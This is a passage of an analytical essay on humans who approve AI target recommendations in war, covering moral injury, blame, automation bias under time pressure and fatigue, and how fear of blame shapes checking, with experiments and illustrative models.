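AI might add to the burden because approvers may be blamed for recommendations they had little ability to judge. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a human who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human who takes the blame similarly protects the system and the organisations that built and deployed it.

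Suppose an AI system recommends a target to an officer, showing a name, a score and an address, and the officer approves a strike that kills a family. Investigators will find the officer's name on the approval. They may have more trouble finding the engineer who chose the training data, or the meeting where someone lowered the cut-off score, and neither of those choices looks like a decision to kill.

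Elish's idea concerns blame from other people, but an officer can suffer moral injury by condemning himself when nobody else accuses him. An officer who is publicly blamed may also be quite sure that he did nothing wrong. Still, blame could plausibly lead to moral injury. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who coined the term "moral injury", defined it as a betrayal of what is right by someone in legitimate authority. An approver whose commanders told him to trust the software and then left him to answer for its error would have good reason to feel betrayed.

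Devitt (2022), a researcher at the University of Queensland, writes that armies tend to blame unlawful or excessive civilian deaths on "bad apples", who kill civilians deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost their judgement under the strain of war. She adds "cooked" apples, good people whom the institution has put in an untenable position because layers of software and procedure nudge or coerce them into complying with an algorithm's assessment. She expects society to punish them anyway, since it will want someone to hold to account.

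Her argument rests on conditions for moral blame. A person must know the situation in which they are deciding and be able to intervene, and the decision must really be theirs. Someone who acted under coercion is not to blame, nor is someone who acted on poor information, unless they kept themselves uninformed.

That last exception matters for the Lavender officers, who say the army did not require them to look at the raw intelligence behind a recommendation. If they had no access to it, or no time, Devitt's conditions largely excuse them for not knowing that a particular man was a civilian. If they could have looked and decided not to bother, they are not excused. They also knew about the 10% error rate. By the definition Devitt uses, it is reckless to foresee a harm and do nothing to prevent it, and an officer can foresee that one target in ten will be wrong without knowing which one. An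 institution can therefore put someone in an untenable position and still leave that person with some of the blame.

Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that many civilian deaths that armies call accidents are the regular product of their rules and procedures. Crawford wants to hold military organisations themselves morally responsible. Critics reply that an organisation can't feel guilt or shame. Devitt acknowledges this objection but sides with Crawford. Whichever side is right about blame, if an army and its software can't feel guilty, only individuals, such as the person who approved the strike, can feel guilt when it goes wrong.

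Devitt's chapter offers reasoning but no measurements of distress. She thinks people in this position might suffer moral injury or might become detached from the work, which looks rather like the numbness of the officer with 36,000 targets waiting.

The view that approvers may lack real control has been gaining support in Washington. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Their claim is about control, though, and it could be correct even if approvers might still feel fine.

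### Feeling responsible for what a machine does

Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, argues in *Conscientious Centaurs* that autonomous weapons might not spare their operators moral injury. He expects operators to become morally *enmeshed* with their machines, so that they feel the machines' acts as partly their own. The usual view is that these weapons will spare soldiers some suffering. Paul Scharre, who wrote a well-known book on the subject, said that if autonomous weapons bore the burden of killing, fewer soldiers would "presumably" suffer moral injury. Alexander replies that this assumes operators will feel little connection to what the weapon does.

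Alexander gets the idea from Bruno Latour, a French philosopher and sociologist who argued that a person and a tool act together as a single "collective". In Latour's example, a chimpanzee uses a stick to knock down a banana, and the chimp and the stick reach it together. Alexander applies this to a Marine with a rifle. The Marine can't control the bullet once it leaves the barrel, and a gust of wind or a passer-by may change whom it hits, but the Marine still feels responsible. A company commander also feels responsible when his troops break the law of war out of his sight, even though each of them acted on their own.

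The commander is the more persuasive of the two examples, because troops, like an autonomous weapon, make their own choices. But a commander has trained his troops and has learned from both the law and military tradition that he must answer for them, whereas an approver has usually not helped train the software. Latour's theory also seems to support either answer. If the human and the machine act as one, the human might feel responsible for the whole act, or might feel that half the responsibility belongs to the machine.

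Alexander calls his article a theoretical exploration, and he has no data on operators. Some of his argument applies poorly to AI target recommendations because it draws on research about troops who treat robots as companions, and few people are likely to become attached to a ranked list. In another respect, his argument fits approvers better than it fits the operators he has in mind, because an approver sees the target and approves it, while someone who launches an autonomous weapon may never learn which target it will choose.

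### What cadets felt in an experiment

Psychologists can test part of this question in the laboratory. They distinguish a person's *sense of agency*, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects, from the responsibility the person reports feeling. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), published in Scientific Reports, Salatino and colleagues had military cadets play drone operators and decide whether to attack, based on the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. The cadets worked in turn without AI support, with an AI biased towards attacking and with one biased towards restraint.

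The cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI, which supports the relief hypothesis. Even the cautious AI had this effect, which suggests that the mere presence of a second adviser was enough. But an indirect measure of the sense of agency rose in the morally difficult situations. At some level, people may still register a decision as very much their own even when they say they feel less responsible for it.

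Cadets are closer to real approvers than the students who take part in most psychology experiments, but they knew that nobody would die. They also gave their answers during the task, so the experiment can show how responsibility feels at the moment of deciding, but not how it would feel a year later, after learning who was killed.

### Relief at the time, injury later

The two hypotheses conflict only if they describe the same moment. When approvers accept a recommendation, they may know little more than a score and an address, and they can take comfort in the machine's track record. They learn the names and ages of the dead later, if at all. A widely used definition of moral injury by the psychologist Brett Litz and colleagues, which Alexander quotes, includes "learning about" acts that violate one's moral beliefs. An approver could therefore feel untroubled on the day of the strike and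 suffer moral injury after reading an investigator's report.

Relying on an AI recommendation may make a mistake harder to live with, even though it made the approval easier at the time. Knowing that the system is right nine times out of ten can reassure an officer approving a list of strangers, but it may no longer comfort him once he learns that it was wrong about a particular family. A quick check might also look much worse in hindsight. An officer who spent two days on a target and got it wrong can tell himself that he did what he could, whereas one who spent 20 seconds knows what he left undone.

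An approver can still use the AI system as an excuse a year later, saying that it had been reliable, that everyone used it and that the army had authorised it. Some people will presumably find this convincing for the rest of their lives.

The Lavender testimony hints that some officers were troubled afterwards. +972 Magazine reports that the army sometimes bombed a house at night when the target was not inside, because officers had not checked in real time. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) quotes one of the magazine's sources on finding out later that a strike had missed its target and killed a family. Another officer described a "dissonance" between colleagues' frustration at not attacking enough and seeing, at the end of the day, that another thousand Gazans had died, most of them civilians. The Guardian presents remarks like this as a sign that some officers had begun to question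 their commanders' approach.

Officers doing the same job reported both relief and unease, but the interviews don't follow any one officer from relief to unease, which would be needed to support the hypothesis. The unease was also mostly about war policy, and someone who thinks the policy was wrong may not regret their own approvals. None of the officers described anything as lasting as moral injury, though at six months it would have been too early to tell.

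Chance also affects which approvers suffer. Philosophers speak of *moral luck* when people judge an act by results that the person could not control, and Alexander uses the idea in his account of enmeshment. Two analysts might each spend 20 seconds on a target and approve it. One target turns out to be a rocket commander and the other a schoolteacher carrying his brother's phone. The analysts were equally careless, but only the second could learn that he made a terrible mistake, and only if somebody tells him. A force that never investigates its strikes may therefore have approvers in good mental health despite many wrongful approvals.

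Jesse Kirkpatrick, who studies military ethics and moral injury at George Mason University, says in *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield* (Campbell, 2026) that moral injury could arise from "nominal responsibility without genuine control". He cautions that whether AI increases moral injury remains an open question, and he wants the military to test how different systems affect the people who use them. The effect may well vary between systems. Software that lets an analyst open the intercepts and images behind a recommendation leaves more of the judgement to the analyst than software that shows only a score, and it gives the analyst more to feel responsible for.

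## How do haste and fatigue change the human check?

Software that shows the intercepts and images behind a recommendation only helps an analyst who has time to open them and is alert enough to take them in. Haste, tiredness and a long run of correct recommendations can each make an analyst check less thoroughly without deciding to. The evidence comes mainly from laboratory tasks. Some involved military cadets or serving personnel, but none appears to have involved people who approve AI target recommendations for a living.

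### What a longer look would cost

Journalists reported figures for Lavender that others dispute, but they can illustrate how long review takes. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,170 hours, or 771 shifts.

An army could probably staff 771 shifts, since 26 reviewers working every day would finish in a month. But a month is a long time in a war, and ten minutes per name wouldn't guarantee a good check. A 10% error rate implies 3,700 wrong names, and reviewers who caught nine in ten of them would still approve 370. If they also rejected 5% of the valid names, they would lose 1,665 genuine targets, which may worry a commander more.

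In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call the claim that Lavender's users had only seconds per target "likely incorrect". Citing a Washington Post investigation, they instead emphasise the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. Haste and the accepted confidence level could both have mattered, since a lower level leaves more errors for hurried reviewers to catch.

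### How a check gets shallower

Suppose an analyst has an hour to check a warehouse that the software has marked as a weapons store. She can study the image, watch a week of video of the traffic, read the intercepts and look the building up on the no-strike list. If she has only two minutes, she will probably skip the video and the intercepts first, because they take longest. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people with an automated aid searched medical X-rays less when they were under more time pressure.

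She may also read the remaining evidence differently once the screen shows "weapons store", taking a covered lorry for a delivery of rockets rather than rice. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) cites the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka as showing that people who rely too heavily on automation can overlook information that contradicts it. If she does so, she has opened a source without really testing the recommendation against it.

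One possible remedy is to show analysts the evidence without a recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, using a simulation of managing uninhabited vehicles. People seemed to scrutinise the extra information more closely when the system gave no recommendation. But they made faster and more accurate decisions with recommendations, and the extra information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. Withholding recommendations to encourage closer scrutiny may therefore reduce accuracy, at least when the system gives good advice.

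Attention also lapses when people spend hours looking for something rare. Smith and colleagues cite research showing that people give up a visual search sooner when there are few items to find. For an approver, the rare item is a bad recommendation, and it becomes rarer as the software improves. A person who has accepted 50 good recommendations in a row has had little reason to keep looking hard. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

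*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. All of the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much that good first impression contributed to the drop.

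The analyst may also treat the absence of a warning as clearance. Smith and colleagues explain that people using a system that marks possible targets may stop searching once they have found one, or assume that the system has marked them all. An *error of omission* is a failure to act because the system raised no alert, such as not checking the no-strike list because the screen shows no outline. The military experiments on automation bias have mostly studied *errors of commission*, in which people follow wrong advice, probably because these are easier to stage.

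### What haste did in a face-matching test

Hua and colleagues tested time pressure on a task similar to what police officers do with a face-recognition match. They showed 129 people in the United States pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated face-recognition system's answer and answered again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

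People changed their answer on 17.7% of trials after a two-second look and on 14.8% after a ten-second look. They relied on the system more after the shorter look because their first answers were worse, so the system contradicted them more often, giving them more occasions to change their answer. An earlier version of the experiment, with an easier set of faces, showed the same pattern, but the effect was not statistically significant.

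Hua and colleagues had also predicted that hurried people would accept more of the system's mistakes, but they found no significant increase. The test was weak because the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time. When the system was wrong, accuracy dropped by 44% in relative terms with two seconds of viewing and by 31% with ten, a difference in the direction they expected.

Participants' confidence in their first answer seems to have strongly affected whether they accepted the system's mistakes. Those who had called their answer a guess switched to the system's wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for those who had been "definitely" sure. Haste could therefore cause some errors indirectly, by making people less sure of what they saw.

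With the system's help, average accuracy rose from 65% to 79%, below the 92.3% that the system would have scored alone. People let some of its mistakes through and overruled some of its correct answers. This suggests that a quick look by an untrained person is a poor safeguard. It doesn't show that police should drop the human check, because an overall accuracy score gives equal weight to a wrongful arrest and a missed suspect, which do different kinds of harm.

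### What a night without sleep did

The best evidence on fatigue comes from a study by Smith and colleagues of 36 active-duty US military personnel formally trained to search sonar scans of the sea floor for threats. They stayed awake for more than 24 hours and did a realistic version of the task four times. In one session, while alert, they worked without help. In the other three, an automatic system marked likely targets, with some false alarms and misses. The last two sessions began at 1 a.m. and 7 a.m., after a day without sleep.

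The participants found about 79% of the main targets when alert and 78% in the final session, when they were tired. They also finished the final session sooner, in 73 minutes instead of 103, and raised fewer false alarms. But their confidence became a poorer guide to their accuracy, and they trusted the system less.

The experiment can't show that the automatic cues protected anyone from fatigue, because nobody worked without them while tired. The cues also hadn't raised the detection rate when people were alert. Everyone did the two most tiring sessions last, so practice may explain some of the speed and may have hidden some of the harm from fatigue.

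Even so, it matters in targeting that tired analysts are worse at judging their own accuracy, because other people act on the confidence they state. In sonar work, confidence ratings help determine what the navy sends to confirm or destroy a suspected threat. A commander who reads "high confidence" on a target folder may not know whether the analyst wrote it at the start of a shift or after a night awake.

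### Why some people defer to the machine and others ignore it

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people play drone operators in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images of places for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each image showed whether enemies or civilians were there. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

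In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants reversed their identification in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54%. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67% of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. A human-like appearance explained little of this, since people still changed their minds 65% of the time with a plain machine that gave its answer in a text box.

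The participants could not check their answers, because the symbol had disappeared and nobody told them how well they or the robot were doing. On average, they rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100. Deferring to a competent partner would have been sensible, but they were wrong to assume the robot was competent. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, although its answers were random. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures and wasn't particularly stressful. The results are better evidence about uncertainty than about haste.

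People deferred much less in experiments that let them see for themselves. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from a partial view of its wings and tail. They then received advice that was right or wrong at random, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

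People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If the pattern holds for approvers, a short introductory course on AI could make them rely on it more than no course at all. However, these rates include every change of answer, even from wrong to right, so they measure reliance on AI rather than automation bias. People also changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds varied both the viewing time and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the increase can't be attributed to haste alone.

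In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer by eye, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

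Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the civilians, but the difference remained after the model adjusted for practice scores. The civilians had also answered in 2022, before three years of intense public attention to AI.

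Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets and the civilians rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because it counts people as following advice only if they changed their answer. Someone who had the right answer from the start and kept it seems to count as having rejected the advice.

Simulated AI labels had no detectable effect on the decisions of a different group of cadets. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian cadets and trainee officers short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops. Participants controlled a simulated remote gun and were allowed to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the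 labels were wrong.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the decisions. The object in the stranger's hands mattered far more. In one series of clips, cadets were much more likely to decide wrongly when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle, meaning they shot people they shouldn't have, and correct labels didn't detectably prevent this. With only 81 participants, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect of the labels.

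Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that the labels could be wrong, and they suspect that some cadets ignored the labels for that reason. They also suggest that people trust their own eyes more than a label. Holbrook's robot had also introduced itself as fallible, yet its partners still deferred to it, so a warning alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Participants who could no longer see the evidence deferred in most cases of disagreement, while those with a person or an aircraft in view mostly kept their own judgement.

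The radiologists don't fit this neatly, because the wrong suggestions swayed many of them even though they had the mammogram in front of them throughout. But rating a mammogram usually takes more interpretation than recognising a rifle, and the radiologists had just watched the system get ten cases right. Approvers probably face both kinds of judgement. Someone looking at a clear picture of a rocket launcher may be hard to mislead, but someone deciding what an ordinary warehouse is used for has much less to go on, and so more reason to rely on the software.

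Some of this deference may have little to do with machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot adviser or a human one. They then gave the cadets a dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice, which is a moral choice rather than a target check. After advice to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Nearly all of them changed it again when the same adviser recommended the opposite. At West Point, too, cadets changed their identifications about as often for a human analyst as for an algorithm. A colleague's recommendation may therefore be as persuasive as the software's, but software can produce far more recommendations in an hour.

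### The Patriot deaths of 2003

Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, tracks incoming aircraft and missiles and helps its crew tell friend from enemy. In 2003, failures in its automated tracking and identification contributed to two friendly-fire accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. An established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings made the accidents more likely.

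A crew that works this way every day learns to trust the system, even if no instructor tells it to. If the system makes an error, the crew may have only seconds to go against both its routine and the system's output. Kahn and colleagues argue that when an organisation's procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation rather than with a bias in the operator. By that reasoning, automation bias only partly explains the Patriot deaths, and telling operators to be more sceptical would have been only part of the remedy.

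In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, made the opposite mistake. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Stress evidently doesn't always make people defer to the machine. It may make them hold on to what they already expect, whether they expect the system to be right or an attack to come.

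### Failing to notice, and noticing but approving anyway

A tired analyst might approve a warehouse as a target without noticing the children's bicycles outside. A frightened analyst might notice them and approve the target anyway, because a refusal seems harder to defend than agreeing with the system. The records of these two wrongful approvals may look identical, even though stress made the first analyst miss the evidence and fear of blame made the second disregard it.

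Sleep, more time per target or fewer targets per shift could help the first analyst. They would help the second much less, because that analyst already knows about the bicycles. An organisation could try to tell the two apart by having analysts record what they saw and doubted before anyone learns the strike's outcome, though a frightened analyst might leave the bicycles out of that record too.

The experiments on haste, fatigue and advice are little help in understanding fear of blame, because mistakes had almost no consequences for the participants. The West Point cadets, for example, earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course for completing the survey, however many aircraft they got wrong.

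## Why can fear of a mistake weaken oversight?

An analyst who notices children's bicycles outside a supposed weapons store may kill a family if she wrongly approves the target, or leave rockets that kill people on her own side if she wrongly rejects it. She probably fears both mistakes, but which one she fears more depends a good deal on her organisation, because it decides which mistakes to investigate and whose career suffers.

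No published study seems to have measured how fear of blame affects people who approve AI target recommendations. The available evidence comes from studies of students and airline pilots working with automated aids, forecasters, hospital staff, and members of the public judging imaginary doctors. Two small illustrative models, with invented numbers, can help apply this evidence to approvers. Both assume an approver who cares only about avoiding blame, which is unfair to most approvers.

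### How blame sets the point of refusal

Let p be the chance that a target is invalid, W the blame an approver expects for a wrongful approval, and R the blame they expect for a wrongful rejection. The expected blame is then p × W for approving and (1 − p) × R for rejecting. An approver who only wants to minimise blame rejects the target when p × W is larger than (1 − p) × R, which happens when p is above R/(W + R).

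If the penalties for wrongly approving a target (W) and wrongly refusing one (R) are both 1, the approver refuses any target that is more than 50% likely to be invalid. Now suppose W falls to 0.5 because "I followed the system" is a fairly good excuse, and R rises to 2 because overriding the system and being wrong looks arrogant. Her threshold rises to 2/2.5, or 80%, so she would approve a strike on a building she thought was three times as likely to be a home as a weapons store.

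After a scandal, the organisation might punish wrongful approvals ten times as harshly. W would then rise to 5 and the threshold would fall to 2/7, or about 29%, so punishment makes people more cautious, at least in this model.

The effect depends on wrongful approvals being discovered. If only one in ten comes to light, the expected blame drops back from 5 to 0.5 and the threshold returns to 80%. Harsh penalties will therefore do little to make people more cautious in a force that rarely investigates its strikes.

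The model leaves out conscience, loyalty and the law. It also assumes that the approver can estimate p and that a correct refusal has no bad consequences for her. In practice, a commander may resent even a correct refusal, because nobody can easily prove that a target was invalid if it was never attacked.

A threshold of 50% isn't right either, because the law favours civilian status in cases of doubt, and most people would think it worse to kill a family than to miss one weapons store. An approver who refuses at 29% may just be following the law. Her refusal is *defensive* if she is mainly protecting herself, for instance if she rejects a strike on a launcher that is about to fire on a town, because nobody will blame her for what the launcher hits.

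### Changing which mistakes people make

Changing the threshold for approval doesn't make anyone better at telling a home from a weapons store. The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011) make this point about intelligence analysts in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. They describe three equally skilled forecasters judging whether countries are developing nuclear weapons. One accepts many false alarms to avoid a single miss, another accepts many misses to avoid a single false alarm, and the third weighs the two errors equally. Accountability can only change the mix of errors unless it changes how the forecasters think or what information they use.

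An invented example shows how this might look in targeting. Suppose an approver receives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are invalid. She thinks 850 look solid, but 30 of these are invalid. Another 100 look doubtful, and 40 of them are invalid. The last 50 look bad, and 30 of them are invalid.

| Blame for a wrongful approval | Blame for a wrongful rejection | Refuses above | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful rejections |
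|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 80% | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 70 | 20 |
| 5 | 2 | 29% | 30 | 80 |

The harshest penalty for wrongful approvals prevents 70 of them, but also leads approvers to refuse 80 valid targets. Commanders who noticed this might complain about timid staff, which would raise R again. The 30 invalid targets that look solid would still be approved under all three thresholds. Approvers have to look harder to catch those, so it matters a great deal whether fear makes them do so or only makes them refuse more often.

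### Do people forgive those who follow the machine?

The 80% threshold rests on the assumption that people forgive an approver more readily for following the software than for overriding it. Experiments on medical negligence are one test of this. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment in which Americans each read one of four stories about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system that the hospital routinely used recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The analysis covered 1,356 people.

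Doctors who accepted a standard recommendation from the AI scored 5.77 on average, and doctors who rejected one scored 3.87. Part of that gap comes from the dose, because doctors who rejected standard advice also gave the unusual high dose. Among doctors who gave the standard dose, the average score was 5.77 if the AI had recommended that dose and 4.55 if it had recommended the high one. Among doctors who gave the high dose, the average was 5.09 if the AI had recommended it and 3.87 if it had not. For both doses, scores were 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave.

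As Tobia and colleagues point out, the doctor in each story either accepted AI advice that was wrong for the patient or rejected advice that was right. Participants in effect compared wrongful approvals with wrongful rejections, and they judged the rejections more harshly.

The effect seems to have shrunk since. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans in 2023. They found the same overall pattern, but for a given dose the AI's agreement made a difference of only 0.42 points. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common, and this result does not support that prediction. But the two samples came from different survey companies, which may explain some of the drop.

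Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The doctors rated a colleague who accepted standard AI advice at 6.03 and one who rejected it at 5.31. A military inquiry, in which officers judge other officers, is probably more like doctors judging a colleague than like an American jury.

The experiments support the direction of the assumption, but they can't show whether W halves or R doubles. Also, both medical errors harm the same patient, whereas in targeting a wrongful approval may kill foreign civilians and a wrongful rejection may kill the force's own soldiers. An inquiry may not treat these deaths alike.

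Ratings of responsibility can also be a poor guide to punishment. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 633 people could spend points to punish decision-makers who had received advice from a human or an AI. Participants rated decision-makers who followed a human's advice as less responsible than those who followed an AI's, but did not punish them any less. An approver may therefore lose her job even if people are very sympathetic about the software.

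### Does having to answer for a decision make people check?

People are *accountable* when they expect to have to justify what they did and to face consequences if the justification fails. In some laboratory studies, accountability reduces automation bias. In a master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published experiments on accountable people who supervise automated systems.

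In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students working with an automated aid made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. There was probably a lot of room for improvement. In a flight simulation described in *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, students without this extra accountability followed an average of 3.92 out of 6 wrong instructions, although they knew that their other instruments were always right.

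The second experiment is closer to targeting. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students do a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. The accountable students seem to have compensated by relying more on their own eyes.

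The results for professionals were less clear. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and made some of them accountable for their performance. This accountability had no significant effect on how they performed. Pilots who said they felt accountable of their own accord were more likely to double-check the automation, but the researchers found this link only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more. Pilots already know that they will answer for a crash, so a reminder from a researcher may add little, and the same could be true of targeting officers.

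Much seems to depend on whom people expect to answer to. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the research on when accountability reduces bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse. According to Wilkins's summary of the review, accountability usually helps most when people learn, before they decide, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. If they do know those views, they can save effort by giving the audience what it wants.

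*Do the Right Thing* shows something similar among staff from several advertising agencies, who took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

An approver in a fast campaign usually knows that her commander wants more targets. She knows less about what an investigator might ask two years later. Accountability to the commander could therefore make her less critical of the software, while accountability to the investigator could make her more critical. The commander's presence in the room probably influences her more than the investigator's power to end her career.

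Anxiety about blame can also impair judgement. Tetlock and Mellers list studies in which accountable people paid more attention to evidence against their own view, and others in which they became defensive, clung to failing decisions or avoided anything ambiguous. An approver who reacts defensively might defend last week's mistaken identification of a warehouse instead of re-examining it.

### Judging the decision or judging the result

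*Outcome accountability* means judging people by whether their decisions turned out well, while *process accountability* means judging them by how they made those decisions. The difference matters in targeting because luck plays a large part in the outcome. If two analysts make the same careless check and only one of them approves a strike on a civilian, an organisation that judges outcomes will punish only that analyst, while one that judges process will treat them alike.

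Tetlock and Mellers report the case against judging analysts by results. The practice can seem unfair and demoralising when analysts can't control the results, and it can encourage herding, in which people stay close to the consensus because their employer can't sack everyone. It can also lead to manipulation. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who earned bonuses only if profits rose on the previous year, changed the timing of shipments to keep profits rising steadily. A targeting cell that had to show a high accuracy rate could similarly fill its list with easy targets.

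Early experiments mostly favoured process accountability, but *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review of that research, also points to its blind spots. In a later experiment, reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to process accountability, outcome accountability, both or neither for a ten-month tournament. Accountable forecasters did better than the rest. Those judged by outcome were more accurate than those judged by process, and their lead grew over time. Process accountability helped people share what they knew, which made others who read their work more accurate. Combining the two gave better accuracy than process alone and better sharing than outcome alone.

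This is strong evidence against the idea that judging people by results always harms their judgement. But a forecasting tournament scores people against what happened, so it shows both overconfidence and excessive caution. Approvers rarely get such feedback. They may never learn that an accurate hit killed the wrong man, and it is hard to tell whether they were right to refuse a target. If a force judges its approvers only by the strikes that reach the newspapers, its outcome accountability leaves out most outcomes, and approvers would have good reason to fear mistakes but little feedback to learn from.

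### When checking becomes a risk

The first model takes the approver's doubt as given, while the second includes whether she would want to find out about a possible mistake.

Suppose that 10% of targets are invalid and that a proper check raises doubt about half of the invalid ones. The approver receives 1 unit of blame for approving an invalid target, or 5 if a doubt was on record, because an investigator can then show that she had reason to stop. Suppose also that her commander needs the targets and she can't really refuse.

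If she doesn't check, one approval in ten is wrong and brings her 1 unit of blame, so her expected blame is 0.10 per target. If she checks, 5% of her approvals are wrong with no doubt on record, which adds 0.05. Another 5% are wrong with a doubt on record, at 5 units each, which adds 0.25. Checking therefore triples her expected blame to 0.30 and saves no one, because the strikes go ahead either way.

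If she can refuse safely, she rejects every target that the check makes her doubt. Only the 5% that the check missed get through, so her expected blame falls to 0.05. If she has to approve the targets she doubts, the same check puts her in danger.

She could also check and write nothing down. Her expected blame would then be 0.10, the same as if she had never checked, unless somebody later proves that she knew. An analyst in this position leaves the bicycles out of her notes, so the commander who reads the folder sees no reservations about the target and may be more confident in it than she was.

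This model also doesn't account for the time real checks take or the false doubts they raise about valid targets. It also omits the many approvers who would check because they don't want to kill a family, even if checking hurt their careers. The figure of 5 is a guess, and none of the experiments above measured how much extra blame a recorded doubt brings.

Experience in radiology suggests that the true difference could be smaller. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once someone points out an abnormality on an X-ray, jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse the expert who missed it. This is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think that something was obvious once one knows how it turned out. Someone who already knows which house the family was in, for example, will spot the bicycles at once. An approver may therefore face a penalty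 well above 1 for an honest miss, even if nobody had recorded a doubt.

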